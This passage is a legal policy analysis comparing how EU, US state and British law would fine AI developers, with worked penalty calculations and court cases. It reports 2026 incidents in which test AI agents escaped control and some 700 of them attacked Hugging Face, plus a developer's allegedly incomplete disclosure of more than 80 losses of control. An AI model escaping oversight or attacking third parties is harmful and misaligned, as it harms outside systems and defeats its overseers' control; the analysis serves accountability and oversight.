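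To set fines, the Commission could adapt a method from competition law or data protection law. To compare the two, take a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, whose maximum fine under Article 101 is therefore €600 million. Each year it sells €2 billion of services in Europe that run on one model, and for a year it has failed to reduce a serious risk from that model.

The Commission's 2006 guidelines on antitrust fines start from the firm's sales of the products concerned in the European Economic Area. The Commission takes up to 30 percent of a year's sales, depending on how serious the infringement was, and multiplies this by the number of years it lasted. For cartels, it adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 percent of a year's sales, however short the infringement was, and it may do so for other infringements. It then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. It can raise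 the fine for a firm with very large turnover outside the market concerned. It should also raise the fine where needed to exceed the firm's illegal gains, if it can estimate them. Finally, it applies the legal ceiling, which in competition law is 10 percent of turnover.

With a gravity share of 5 percent, one year of the breach gives €100 million. An entry fee of 15 percent adds €300 million. If the Commission then raises the total by 20 percent because of the developer's size, the fine is €480 million, or 80 percent of the ceiling. With a gravity share of 15 percent, the result would be €720 million, which the Commission would have to cut to the €600 million ceiling. This method was designed for a ceiling more than three times as high, so under the AI Act, serious and very serious breaches by the same firm could receive the same fine.

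The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted its own guidelines in 2023 for fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Regulators first set a starting amount as a share of the legal maximum, which is up to 10 percent for infringements of low seriousness, 10 to 20 percent for medium and 20 to 100 percent for high. They can reduce this amount for smaller firms, but not for those with turnover above €500 million, because the legal maximum for those firms already rises with their size. They then adjust for aggravating and mitigating factors, check that the fine does not exceed the legal maximum, and assess whether it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

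If the Commission classed the developer's breach as of medium seriousness and set the starting amount at 15 percent of the maximum, the fine would start at €90 million. Adding a third because the developer had ignored a warning from its own staff would bring it to €120 million, a quarter of the antitrust result. If the Commission instead classed the breach as highly serious, the starting amount could be from €120 million to €600 million, so the choice of category affects the fine more than any later step.

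Neither method raises the fine to account for the chance that a breach goes unpunished. If the developer had saved €100 million by not addressing the risk and had a 25 percent chance of being fined, deterrence would require a fine of €400 million (€100 million divided by 0.25), and only the antitrust figure would exceed that. Most of the antitrust figure comes from the entry fee. Such a fee would be especially useful for AI because a breach such as skipping an evaluation may last only a few weeks, and a fine that depends mainly on duration would then be very small.

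However, the antitrust method has a serious weakness: models that are still being tested or are given away have no sales, so the calculation would start from zero. The 2006 guidelines allow the Commission to depart from the method in particular cases, but for AI those cases could be common. A better design might use the data protection categories to set the starting amount, add a minimum sum for any deliberate breach, and raise the total where the estimated gain requires it. Publishing this method would let firms predict their fines, and some might treat them as a cost of doing business. That is a danger only if the fines are too low, because a board that sees a breach will probably cost more than it earns has a good reason to prevent it.

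### How close fines come to their ceilings

Experience under other EU laws suggests that ceilings greatly overstate what large companies pay. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, allows up to 6 percent. The table compares several very large fines with the turnover of the whole corporate group in the year before the decision, converted into euros at average exchange rates. (TikTok's owner, ByteDance, publishes no full accounts, so its figures rest on press reports of about $155 billion in revenue.)

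| Company and date | Law and ceiling | Fine as first imposed | Share of turnover | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, July 2021 | GDPR, 4% | €746 million | 0.2% | 6% |
| Meta, May 2023 | GDPR, 4% | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
| TikTok, May 2025 | GDPR, 4% | €530 million | 0.4% | 9% |
| Google, September 2025 | Antitrust, 10% | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | 9% |

Of the fines in the table, Meta's, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, came closest to the legal maximum, and it shows how much the method for setting a fine can matter. The Irish regulator had proposed no fine, but other European regulators objected, and the Data Protection Board instructed Ireland to impose one, starting from between 20 and 100 percent of the maximum. The final sum was near the bottom of that range. The Commission has been willing to go well beyond the shares in the table. It fined Google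 about 4.4 percent of Alphabet's turnover in the Android case, or 44 percent of the maximum.

In December 2025 the Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million on the social network X, for a misleading verification badge and transparency failings. The fine is about 5 percent of X's annual turnover, close to the ceiling, based on press estimates of $2.5 billion to $3 billion in revenue. The share is much smaller if the turnover of Elon Musk's other companies also counts. The Commission said it had considered the nature, gravity and duration of the infringements, which are also the factors in Article 101, but it did not publish a formula. The case took two years after proceedings opened.

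A handful of cases are too few to predict how the Commission will use Article 101, and low percentages do not prove that the fines were too low, since some breaches may have been minor. For a sense of scale, if the developer with €20 billion in turnover were fined at the same share of the ceiling as Meta, it would pay about €160 million, and at TikTok's share about €55 million. With a one-in-four chance of a sanction, those fines would deter only breaches worth less than about €40 million and €14 million respectively. The Commission could raise deterrence considerably under the present law by fining closer to the ceiling.

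### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can impose fines, but it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on a provider's model. These channels could deter breaches more than a larger fine would, because breaches inside a laboratory are hard to discover from outside.

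The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, according to 虎嗅网. The requests also covered copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The safety questions covered outside evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, citing a speech by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner).

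The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves. Christoph says that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that the advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

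The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If a case opened in January 2027 and took as long as the one against X, a fine would come in early 2029, about two and a half years after the incidents.

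Any such case will have to settle the dispute over whether the Act covers testing before release. The argument against coverage rests partly on the exclusion of models still in research and development. It also rests on the Act's definition of a "provider" as a firm that places a model on the market, from which 虎嗅网 concludes that the duties to evaluate models and report incidents may not apply to a model that its developer never meant to release. The article on the Act's scope, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise refers to providers "placing on the market" AI models.

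There are also good arguments that the Act applies. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack had already been released, and the exclusion is much harder to apply to that model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that view, the breach would be in how OpenAI managed risk. If poor practices continued after 2 August, the Commission could fine OpenAI for the later conduct without applying its new power retroactively.

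The Commission may be able to avoid much of this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, so both are providers, whatever the status of the models they were testing. If either gave a misleading answer to a formal request about its released models, the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of turnover for that alone.

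## Penalties per violation: US state laws and federal proposals

The EU limits the total fine and lets the Commission set the amount within that limit. California and New York instead limit the penalty for each violation, so a court that finds 50 violations can impose 50 times as much. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations, and SB 53's penalty clause gives no rule for counting them.

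### Why both states cut their maximum penalties

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes four breaches by a large frontier developer: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own safety framework. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

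An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the reduction among several changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

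SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed far larger penalties. For violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have owed $100 million for a first violation. In his veto message, quoted in an earlier California Assembly analysis, Newsom accepted that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". A maximum of $1 million is hard to call severe, since it is less than a day's revenue for any firm it applies to.

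New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act reduces these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul presented the amended law as a common standard with California, which explains why New York adopted California's figure for a first violation but does not show that the amount is right.

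In the earlier example, deterring the developer from skipping the evaluation required a $400 million penalty. If skipping it counts as one violation, SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million, and with a one in four chance of a sanction, the expected penalty is at most $250,000. A court would have to find 400 violations to reach $400 million at the present maximum, or 40 at the original maximum of $10 million.

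### What counts as one violation

SB 53's wording suggests how to count most breaches. The clause refers to "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident", so a court could naturally count one violation for each missing document, misleading statement or unreported incident. The wording suggests no such unit for departing from a safety framework. A developer that neglects a promised safeguard for two months might have committed one violation, one for each model it left unprotected, or one for each day. The clause does not mention days, although California's legislature has written daily penalties into other laws, including parts of the Water Code. A developer would argue that the legislature deliberately left them out of SB 53.

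Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor AI agents constantly during internal tests. For 60 days it tests two models without monitoring, and agents escape 12 times. Meanwhile, it assures a million customers that monitoring is constant, in three published documents that contain five false statements in total. The table applies SB 53's maximum penalty and the $2,500 maximum under California's general consumer law to this example.

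| What the court counts | Number | At $1 million each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broken promise | 1 | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Models | 2 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Documents | 3 | $3 million | $7,500 |
| Statements | 5 | $5 million | $12,500 |
| Incidents | 12 | $12 million | $30,000 |
| Days | 60 | $60 million | $150,000 |
| Customers | 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion |

A court would surely refuse to treat each customer as a separate violation of SB 53, with a penalty of up to $1 million each, because the law requires developers to inform the public and the state and creates no separate duty to each customer. Courts commonly count violations per person in consumer law, where the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation.

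New York's two penalty tiers add another uncertainty. If a court treated all but the first of 60 daily violations as later violations, the maximum would be $178 million. If a violation counted as a later one only when committed after a judgment on an earlier one, it would be $60 million.

The unit used to count violations also affects developers' incentives. If penalties are counted per document, a year-long breach costs no more than a day-long one. Counting per day gives a firm a reason to end a breach early, but it works much better for continuing failures than for a single lie that wins a large contract the day it is published. Counting per incident can discourage a firm from looking for incidents, unless failing to look is itself a violation. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by setting a unit for each duty, such as each day for a missing document and each model release for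 a skipped evaluation.

### How California courts count

California judges have decades of experience counting violations under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the sellers made false claims to, regardless of how many claims they made to that person. Later courts have held that what counts as one violation depends on the circumstances.

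*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the count can become. The company had marketed pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, without properly disclosing its dangers. The trial court counted a violation each time the company circulated a deceptive message, such as in a brochure or the instructions supplied with a device. It found about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. The state did not have to prove that each message had misled someone. The Court of Appeal accepted this method for written materials, but it reduced the total to $302 million by removing about $42 million for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

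Both the US and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines. California courts consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, what similar laws allow, and whether the defendant can pay. The Court of Appeal held that the penalty against Johnson & Johnson, which was less than half a percent of the company's net worth of about $70 billion, was not excessive.

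A very large developer could therefore hardly object that it can't afford the penalty. It would have a better argument that its violation caused no harm, because safety duties deal with risks that may never materialise. The state could reply that potential harm also counts, as the US Supreme Court accepted in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). But that case concerned punitive damages, and a court might be more cautious about a civil penalty for a near miss.

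### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses them of violating the Unfair Competition Law, a consumer law, and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

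California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested its models, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Bonta says that the attack "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Proving that would also help considerably to prove negligence. For the nuisance claim, he cites the danger that runaway agents pose to power grids, hospitals and financial institutions (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

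The complaint includes figures that could affect the penalty. About 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

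Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of money obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The surrender of profits could be the largest sum, and it directly targets the developer's gain. But the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned from careless testing, and a model not yet on sale would have no profits to surrender.

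OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI also says the incident did not affect customer data or its services. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers. OpenAI may be less to blame for the escapes because other laboratories face the same problem, but this doesn't answer the claim that it misdescribed its safeguards.

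The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision, but not SB 53, and news reports of the suit do not explain why. SB 53 could still matter, since a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Headwaters Wire reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, an allegation that would fit SB 53 fairly well.

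A claim that OpenAI failed to report the incidents to the state would be weaker, because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The bill's sponsors agreed during the legislative process to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, and notes that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the European AI Office.

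### What 80 losses of control could cost

If the court counts 80 losses of control at $2,500 each, each defendant owes at most $200,000, or $400,000 for the two together. The pause in training its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, which the complaint mentions, probably cost OpenAI far more. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million each, the same 80 losses of control would bring a penalty of $80 million. If the chance of a sanction is one in four, a $400,000 penalty deters only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the firm, while an $80 million penalty deters those worth less than $20 million.

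The state would struggle to obtain the $80 million. SB 53 does not prohibit losing control of a model, so each loss would have to involve a separate violation: a failure to follow the framework, a false statement or a failure to report. Violations before the law came into force on 1 January 2026 would not count.

If the court counted violations in other units, a consumer law with a maximum of $2,500 per violation could produce a heavier penalty than an AI law with a maximum of $1 million. Counting each of the 17,600 hostile actions would allow up to $44 million from each defendant. If Bonta proved that OpenAI had made misleading safety claims to a million Californian customers, counting each customer would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. This way of counting would be closest to the one in the Johnson & Johnson case, though the judge could choose a much lower sum per violation,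 and the constitutional limit would apply.

Any count of violations also depends on evidence that the defendant holds. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and accuses OpenAI of answering with blog posts, public information and redacted messages while withholding details of "the full universe of incidents". A penalty per violation gives any firm a financial reason to withhold such details, because each incident it discloses can increase the total penalty. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 sets no penalty for an incomplete answer, so Bonta has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

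Four advocacy groups are also suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under consumer law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They seek court orders rather than penalties, which only public prosecutors can collect under that law. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users when Bonta filed his case. If several states penalised the same misleading safety claim under their own consumer laws, a developer's total penalty would grow with the number of states, even if each state counted violations cautiously.

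### The Midas Project's complaint about a model release

SB 53 could have had a more direct test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting deceptively or escaping control, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI said its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the model had not been shown to do so.

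A violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Fines that large would require more than one violation, since the maximum for each is $1 million. A single release without a promised safeguard could count as just one violation, and a false claim to have complied with the framework would be another. The total would be much higher only if violations were counted daily. Nolan reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws, including SB 53.

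The dispute is over the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote. A developer with an ambiguous framework can choose the reading that suits it, and SB 53's good-faith exemption may then cover its statements about compliance. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, there would be no violation and so no penalty. Watchdogs can publicise an alleged breach, but they can't sue for the penalty, so the case would go no further unless the attorney general took it up.

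### Federal proposals

Existing federal consumer law settles one part of the counting problem by treating each day that a company continues to disobey a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order as a separate violation. In 2019, when the maximum penalty was about $42,500 per violation, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order on privacy. The payment was about 9 percent of the company's revenue for the previous year, a larger share than in any of the EU cases described earlier. But because Facebook settled, no court had to decide how many violations there had been.

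A bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would penalize AI developers $250,000 per violation per day. A developer that failed to publish a required document for a year would owe about $91 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a California court counted the document once. The total also grows while a breach stays hidden, which partly offsets the low chance of discovery.

The same rate is a weaker deterrent against the skipped evaluation. Thirty days at $250,000 a day comes to $7.5 million, and a single violation would have to last 1,600 days, or more than four years, to reach the $400 million needed for deterrence. The penalty's effect would depend heavily on when the violation ends. If it continues until the developer runs the missing evaluation, the developer has a reason to run it late rather than never. If it ends when the model goes on sale, a developer that skipped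 the evaluation the day before the launch might owe for only one day.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, three broader proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. A 30-day block would cancel the gain for the developer that skipped its evaluation to release 30 days early, however a court counted violations. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then claim its losses, which would depend on the damage and not on the number of agents that caused it.

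## Criminal fines scaled to turnover: British health and safety law

British health and safety law sets no cap on fines, whereas EU law caps them at a share of turnover and the US state laws cap the penalty for each violation. A company that exposes people to danger commits a crime, and the judge works out the fine from published tables, according to how blameworthy the company was, how much risk it created and how large it is.

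### An offence of creating risk

The main duties come from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their staff, and section 3 requires them to run their business without exposing anyone else to health or safety risks. Both duties apply only so far as is "reasonably practicable". A company also commits an offence if it breaks more specific regulations, such as those on guarding machinery. Corporate manslaughter, which requires a death, is a separate crime.

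A company can commit an offence under the 1974 Act without anyone being hurt. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, says, "The offence is in creating a risk of harm." A company that runs an unguarded machine for a year breaks the law even if nobody ever touches the machine.

The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company exposed people to a risk. If the company claims it did everything reasonably practicable, section 40 of the Act requires it to prove this, though only on the balance of probabilities. British courts have held since 1949 that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the economic theory described earlier, a company could skip a £12 million precaution that would reduce expected harm by £10 million, but British law would probably require it.

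### From the breach to the fine

Since 1 February 2016, courts in England and Wales have used the current guideline to sentence every organisation convicted of these offences. The court first assesses culpability, which has four levels. Culpability is "very high" if the company breached its duty deliberately, and usually "high" if it ignored its employees' concerns or lacked measures recognised as standard in its industry. It is "medium" if the company had safety systems but did not follow them well enough, and "low" if the company did not fall far short of the standard.

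The court then places the harm in one of four categories, based on how serious it could have been and how likely it was. A high likelihood of death falls in category 1, the most serious, and a low likelihood in category 3. If the breach endangered several people or was a significant cause of actual harm, the court must consider moving up a category or moving substantially up within the range.

The court uses one of four tables, depending on turnover: up to £2 million, £2 million to £10 million, £10 million to £50 million, or £50 million and over. The table for the largest group gives these starting points, with the range in brackets.

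| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Harm category 2 | Harm category 3 | Harm category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million (£2.6 million–£10 million) | £2 million (£1 million–£5.25 million) | £1 million (£500,000–£2.7 million) | £500,000 (£240,000–£1.3 million) |
| High | £2.4 million (£1.5 million–£6 million) | £1.1 million (£550,000–£2.9 million) | £540,000 (£250,000–£1.45 million) | £240,000 (£120,000–£700,000) |
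| Medium | £1.3 million (£800,000–£3.25 million) | £600,000 (£300,000–£1.5 million) | £300,000 (£130,000–£750,000) | £130,000 (£50,000–£350,000) |
| Low | £300,000 (£180,000–£700,000) | £100,000 (£35,000–£250,000) | £35,000 (£10,000–£140,000) | £10,000 (£3,000–£60,000) |

Culpability affects the fine at least as much as harm does. In harm category 3, the starting point for a deliberate breach is almost 29 times that for a minor lapse.

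For a company with turnover of £50 million, the top starting point is 8 percent of turnover and the top of the range is 20 percent, both above the EU's 3 percent ceiling for AI developers. For a company with turnover of £5 billion, the same sums are 0.08 and 0.2 percent. The smallest firms face the largest shares. The top starting point for a company with turnover of £2 million is £250,000, or 12.5 percent. The Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety offences, corporate manslaughter and food safety and hygiene offences* (2015), a paper for the Council's own members, acknowledged this pattern and explained that the Council wanted to keep an older principle that the fine for a breach causing death should seldom be less than £100,000.

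After finding a figure in the table, the court must check it against the company's finances as a whole. The fine must have "a real economic impact" that shows managers and shareholders the need to comply. The court may lower the fine if the company's profit margin is small, or raise it if the margin is large. In some bad cases, a fine that puts the company out of business may be acceptable. The court also considers the fine's effect on staff, customers and the local economy, but not on shareholders or directors.

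This check matters because turnover can be a poor guide to what a company can pay. The Sentencing Council's *Health and safety offences, corporate manslaughter and food safety and hygiene offences* (2015), a response to a public consultation, cites the Electrical Contractors' Association's example of a contractor with £10 million in turnover and only about £100,000 in profit. A fine for a breach of medium culpability could exceed such a firm's annual profit. The Council kept turnover as the starting point, partly because courts can easily find it in a company's accounts.

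The court should normally add to the fine any money the company gained or saved through the breach. Under the guideline, offending should not be cheaper than taking proper precautions. But adding the gain once is enough to deter only if the company is certain to be caught. In the earlier example of the skipped evaluation, this step would add only a quarter of the sum needed.

### Nestlé's fine, step by step

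In February 2016 an unguarded roller at Nestlé's Halifax factory trapped the arm of a worker, Andrew Jones, and broke two bones. The company eventually pleaded guilty to failing to prevent access to dangerous machinery. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Nestle UK* (2021) explains how the trial judge set the fine.

The judge found medium culpability, because Nestlé had assessed the machine's risks without involving its operators. The possible injury was in the middle level of seriousness and its likelihood was medium, which put the case in harm category 3. Nestlé's turnover was £1.675 billion, so he began with the table for large organisations and then went beyond it.

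| Step | Fine after this step |
|---|---|
| Starting point for medium culpability and harm category 3 | £300,000 |
| Increase because other workers were at risk and the breach caused an injury | £500,000 |
| Increase for the company's size and a previous conviction over a fatal accident | £1 million |
| Reduction for cooperation and for its response to the accident | £800,000 |
| Reduction of 20% for a late guilty plea | £640,000 |

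The Court of Appeal refused Nestlé permission to appeal, endorsed each step and observed that turnover was the main reason for the size of the fine. The £640,000 fine was still about 0.04 percent of Nestlé's turnover, or a little over three hours of sales. For the same breach, a company with £50 million in turnover and a clean record would have faced a fine of £500,000 before any reductions, which is 1 percent of its turnover.

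### Companies far above £50 million

The guideline has no table for a "very large organisation", one whose turnover very greatly exceeds £50 million. The Court of Appeal has repeatedly refused to supply one. In *Places for People Homes* (2021), it held that the Sentencing Council had deliberately chosen not to define the term and that judges should not define it themselves (Green and Mallon, 2021, *Sentencing very large organisations*). Green and Mallon infer from the case law that a company with turnover below £250 million is unlikely to count as very large, but no judgment has set that threshold.

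Part of the reason is that any new threshold would leave even larger companies above it, as the Criminal Bar Association pointed out when the Council consulted. Scaling fines in proportion to turnover could also produce absurd results. Tata Steel had turnover of about £4 billion, 80 times the threshold, when workers lost fingers in unguarded machinery. The starting point for one of the two offences was £1.1 million for a large organisation, and multiplying it by 80 would have given £88 million.

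The leading case on very large organisations was a pollution case, decided under a separate guideline with a similar structure. Thames Water had failed to deal properly with blocked pumps, and untreated sewage reached a brook, which recovered within six months. The trial judge multiplied the figures for a large company by five and, after allowing for mitigation, fined the company £250,000. In 2015 the Court of Appeal rejected the multiplication as "mechanistic" but said it would readily have upheld a much higher fine, according to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal supports major increases in environmental fines* (2015). The court said a fine for a deliberate breach that causes the most serious harm might equal up to 100 percent of a year's pre-tax profit, even if that exceeded £100 million. Kingsley Napley (2015) reported that Thames Water's profit was £346 million, more than a thousand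 times the fine.

*Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017) concerned a self-employed contractor who died after a conveyor knocked over his working platform. Culpability and the likelihood of harm were both low, which gave a starting point of £35,000. The Court of Appeal raised this to £250,000 because a man had died, and then to £500,000 because Whirlpool's turnover was about £700 million. The court then reduced the fine to £300,000 for mitigation and a guilty plea, less than half the £700,000 the trial judge had imposed. It said there was "no linear approach" to turnover.

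In practice, judges have roughly doubled the figure for very large companies, almost regardless of their size. The table shows three cases. Nestlé's increase also reflects its previous conviction. Tata Steel's final fine, reported in the New Law Journal's *R (Health and Safety Executive) v Tata Steel UK Ltd* (2017), covers both of its offences.

| Company | Turnover | Figure before and after the increase for size | Final fine | Share of turnover |
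|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool | £711 million | £250,000 to £500,000 | £300,000 | 0.04% |
| Nestlé | £1.675 billion | £500,000 to £1 million | £640,000 | 0.04% |
| Tata Steel | About £4 billion | £1.1 million to £2.4 million | £1.5 million | 0.04% |

The increase also doubled the figure in *Places for People Homes*, from £1 million to £2 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Tata Steel was more than five times the size of Whirlpool, but its multiple was only slightly larger. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that a fine should be proportionate to a company's means. It makes more sense if judges think there is a limit to the fine that an injury to one or two people can justify, whoever caused it.

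### The 2025 change of wording

The Environment Agency, which prosecutes polluters, complained that the guidance on very large organisations lacked detail. It argued that a £5 million fine affects a company with £200 million in turnover much more than one with £4 billion. From 1 June 2025, the Sentencing Council replaced wording that it "may be necessary" to go outside the range for large companies with wording that courts "should consider" doing so, according to its *Miscellaneous amendments*. The new text also repeats the main points of the case law: there is no precise threshold, a mathematical formula can't produce the right sentence, and the fine must be large enough for managers and shareholders to see the need to comply.

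Lawyers disagree about the effect. Kevin Bridges, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Very large organisations’ face higher fines under Sentencing Council guidance*, thinks starting points could rise significantly. Gowling WLG's *Very large organisations sentencing guidelines* treats the change as incremental. In *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2024* (2024), the Sentencing Council forecast minimal impact, with higher fines in perhaps a small number of cases, but at that point it still planned to keep the words "may be necessary".

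Fines seem most likely to rise modestly. Judges who follow the Court of Appeal already go outside the range, so the new wording changes little for them. It could matter more in magistrates' courts, which hear less serious cases and, according to the Environment Agency, now sentence most of the very large companies it prosecutes. The wording still does not specify how far outside the range a fine should go. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which surveyed solicitors and barristers for the consultation, found that judges varied considerably in their approach to very large organisations and warned of "wildly differing" fines without firmer guidance.

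### How fines changed after 2016

Fines rose steeply after the 2016 guideline took effect. The Sentencing Council's *Health and safety guideline assessment* compared ten-month periods before and after the change. The average fine on an organisation rose from £40,500 to £221,700, and the median from £12,000 to £60,000.

The Council also analysed 290 prosecutions by the Health and Safety Executive, the main enforcement agency, over two periods of 16 months.

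| Size of organisation | Median fine before | Median fine after |
|---|---|---|
| Micro and small | £20,100 | £45,200 |
| Medium | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Large and very large | £25,000 | £370,800 |

Before 2016, a company's size made almost no difference to the typical fine, although the law already required judges to consider an offender's means. Afterwards, the typical fine on a large company was about eight times that on a small one. The Sentencing Council cautions that later cases may have been more serious, and that magistrates had gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015. Neither factor seems likely to explain why fines rose almost fifteenfold for large companies but only about twofold for small ones. The published sentencing tables probably explain much of the difference, but these figures do not measure whether workplaces became safer.

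Some fines have been much larger than those in the appeal cases above. In 2016 the Court of Appeal upheld a £3 million fine on the oil company ConocoPhillips, according to the New Law Journal's *R (Health and Safety Executive) v Conocophillips (UK) Ltd* (2016). That year a judge also fined Merlin £5 million, about 0.4 percent of the group's annual revenue, for a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers that seriously injured several passengers. Transport for London received a £10 million fine in 2023 for a tram crash that killed seven people. This was also well under 1 percent of its annual income, which runs to billions of pounds.

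The pollution guideline lets judges fine a company a much larger share of its turnover when the breach is deliberate and prolonged. In 2021 a judge fined Southern Water £90 million, roughly a tenth of a year's turnover, for thousands of illegal sewage discharges over almost six years. The small shares of turnover taken in health and safety cases therefore reflect how judges assess those offences more than any limit on their powers.

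### What would work for AI developers

Fining a company for the risk it creates would suit AI well. A dangerous near miss can fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, but under the British approach, a court would consider how bad the outcome could have been and how likely it was, even if luck had prevented any damage.

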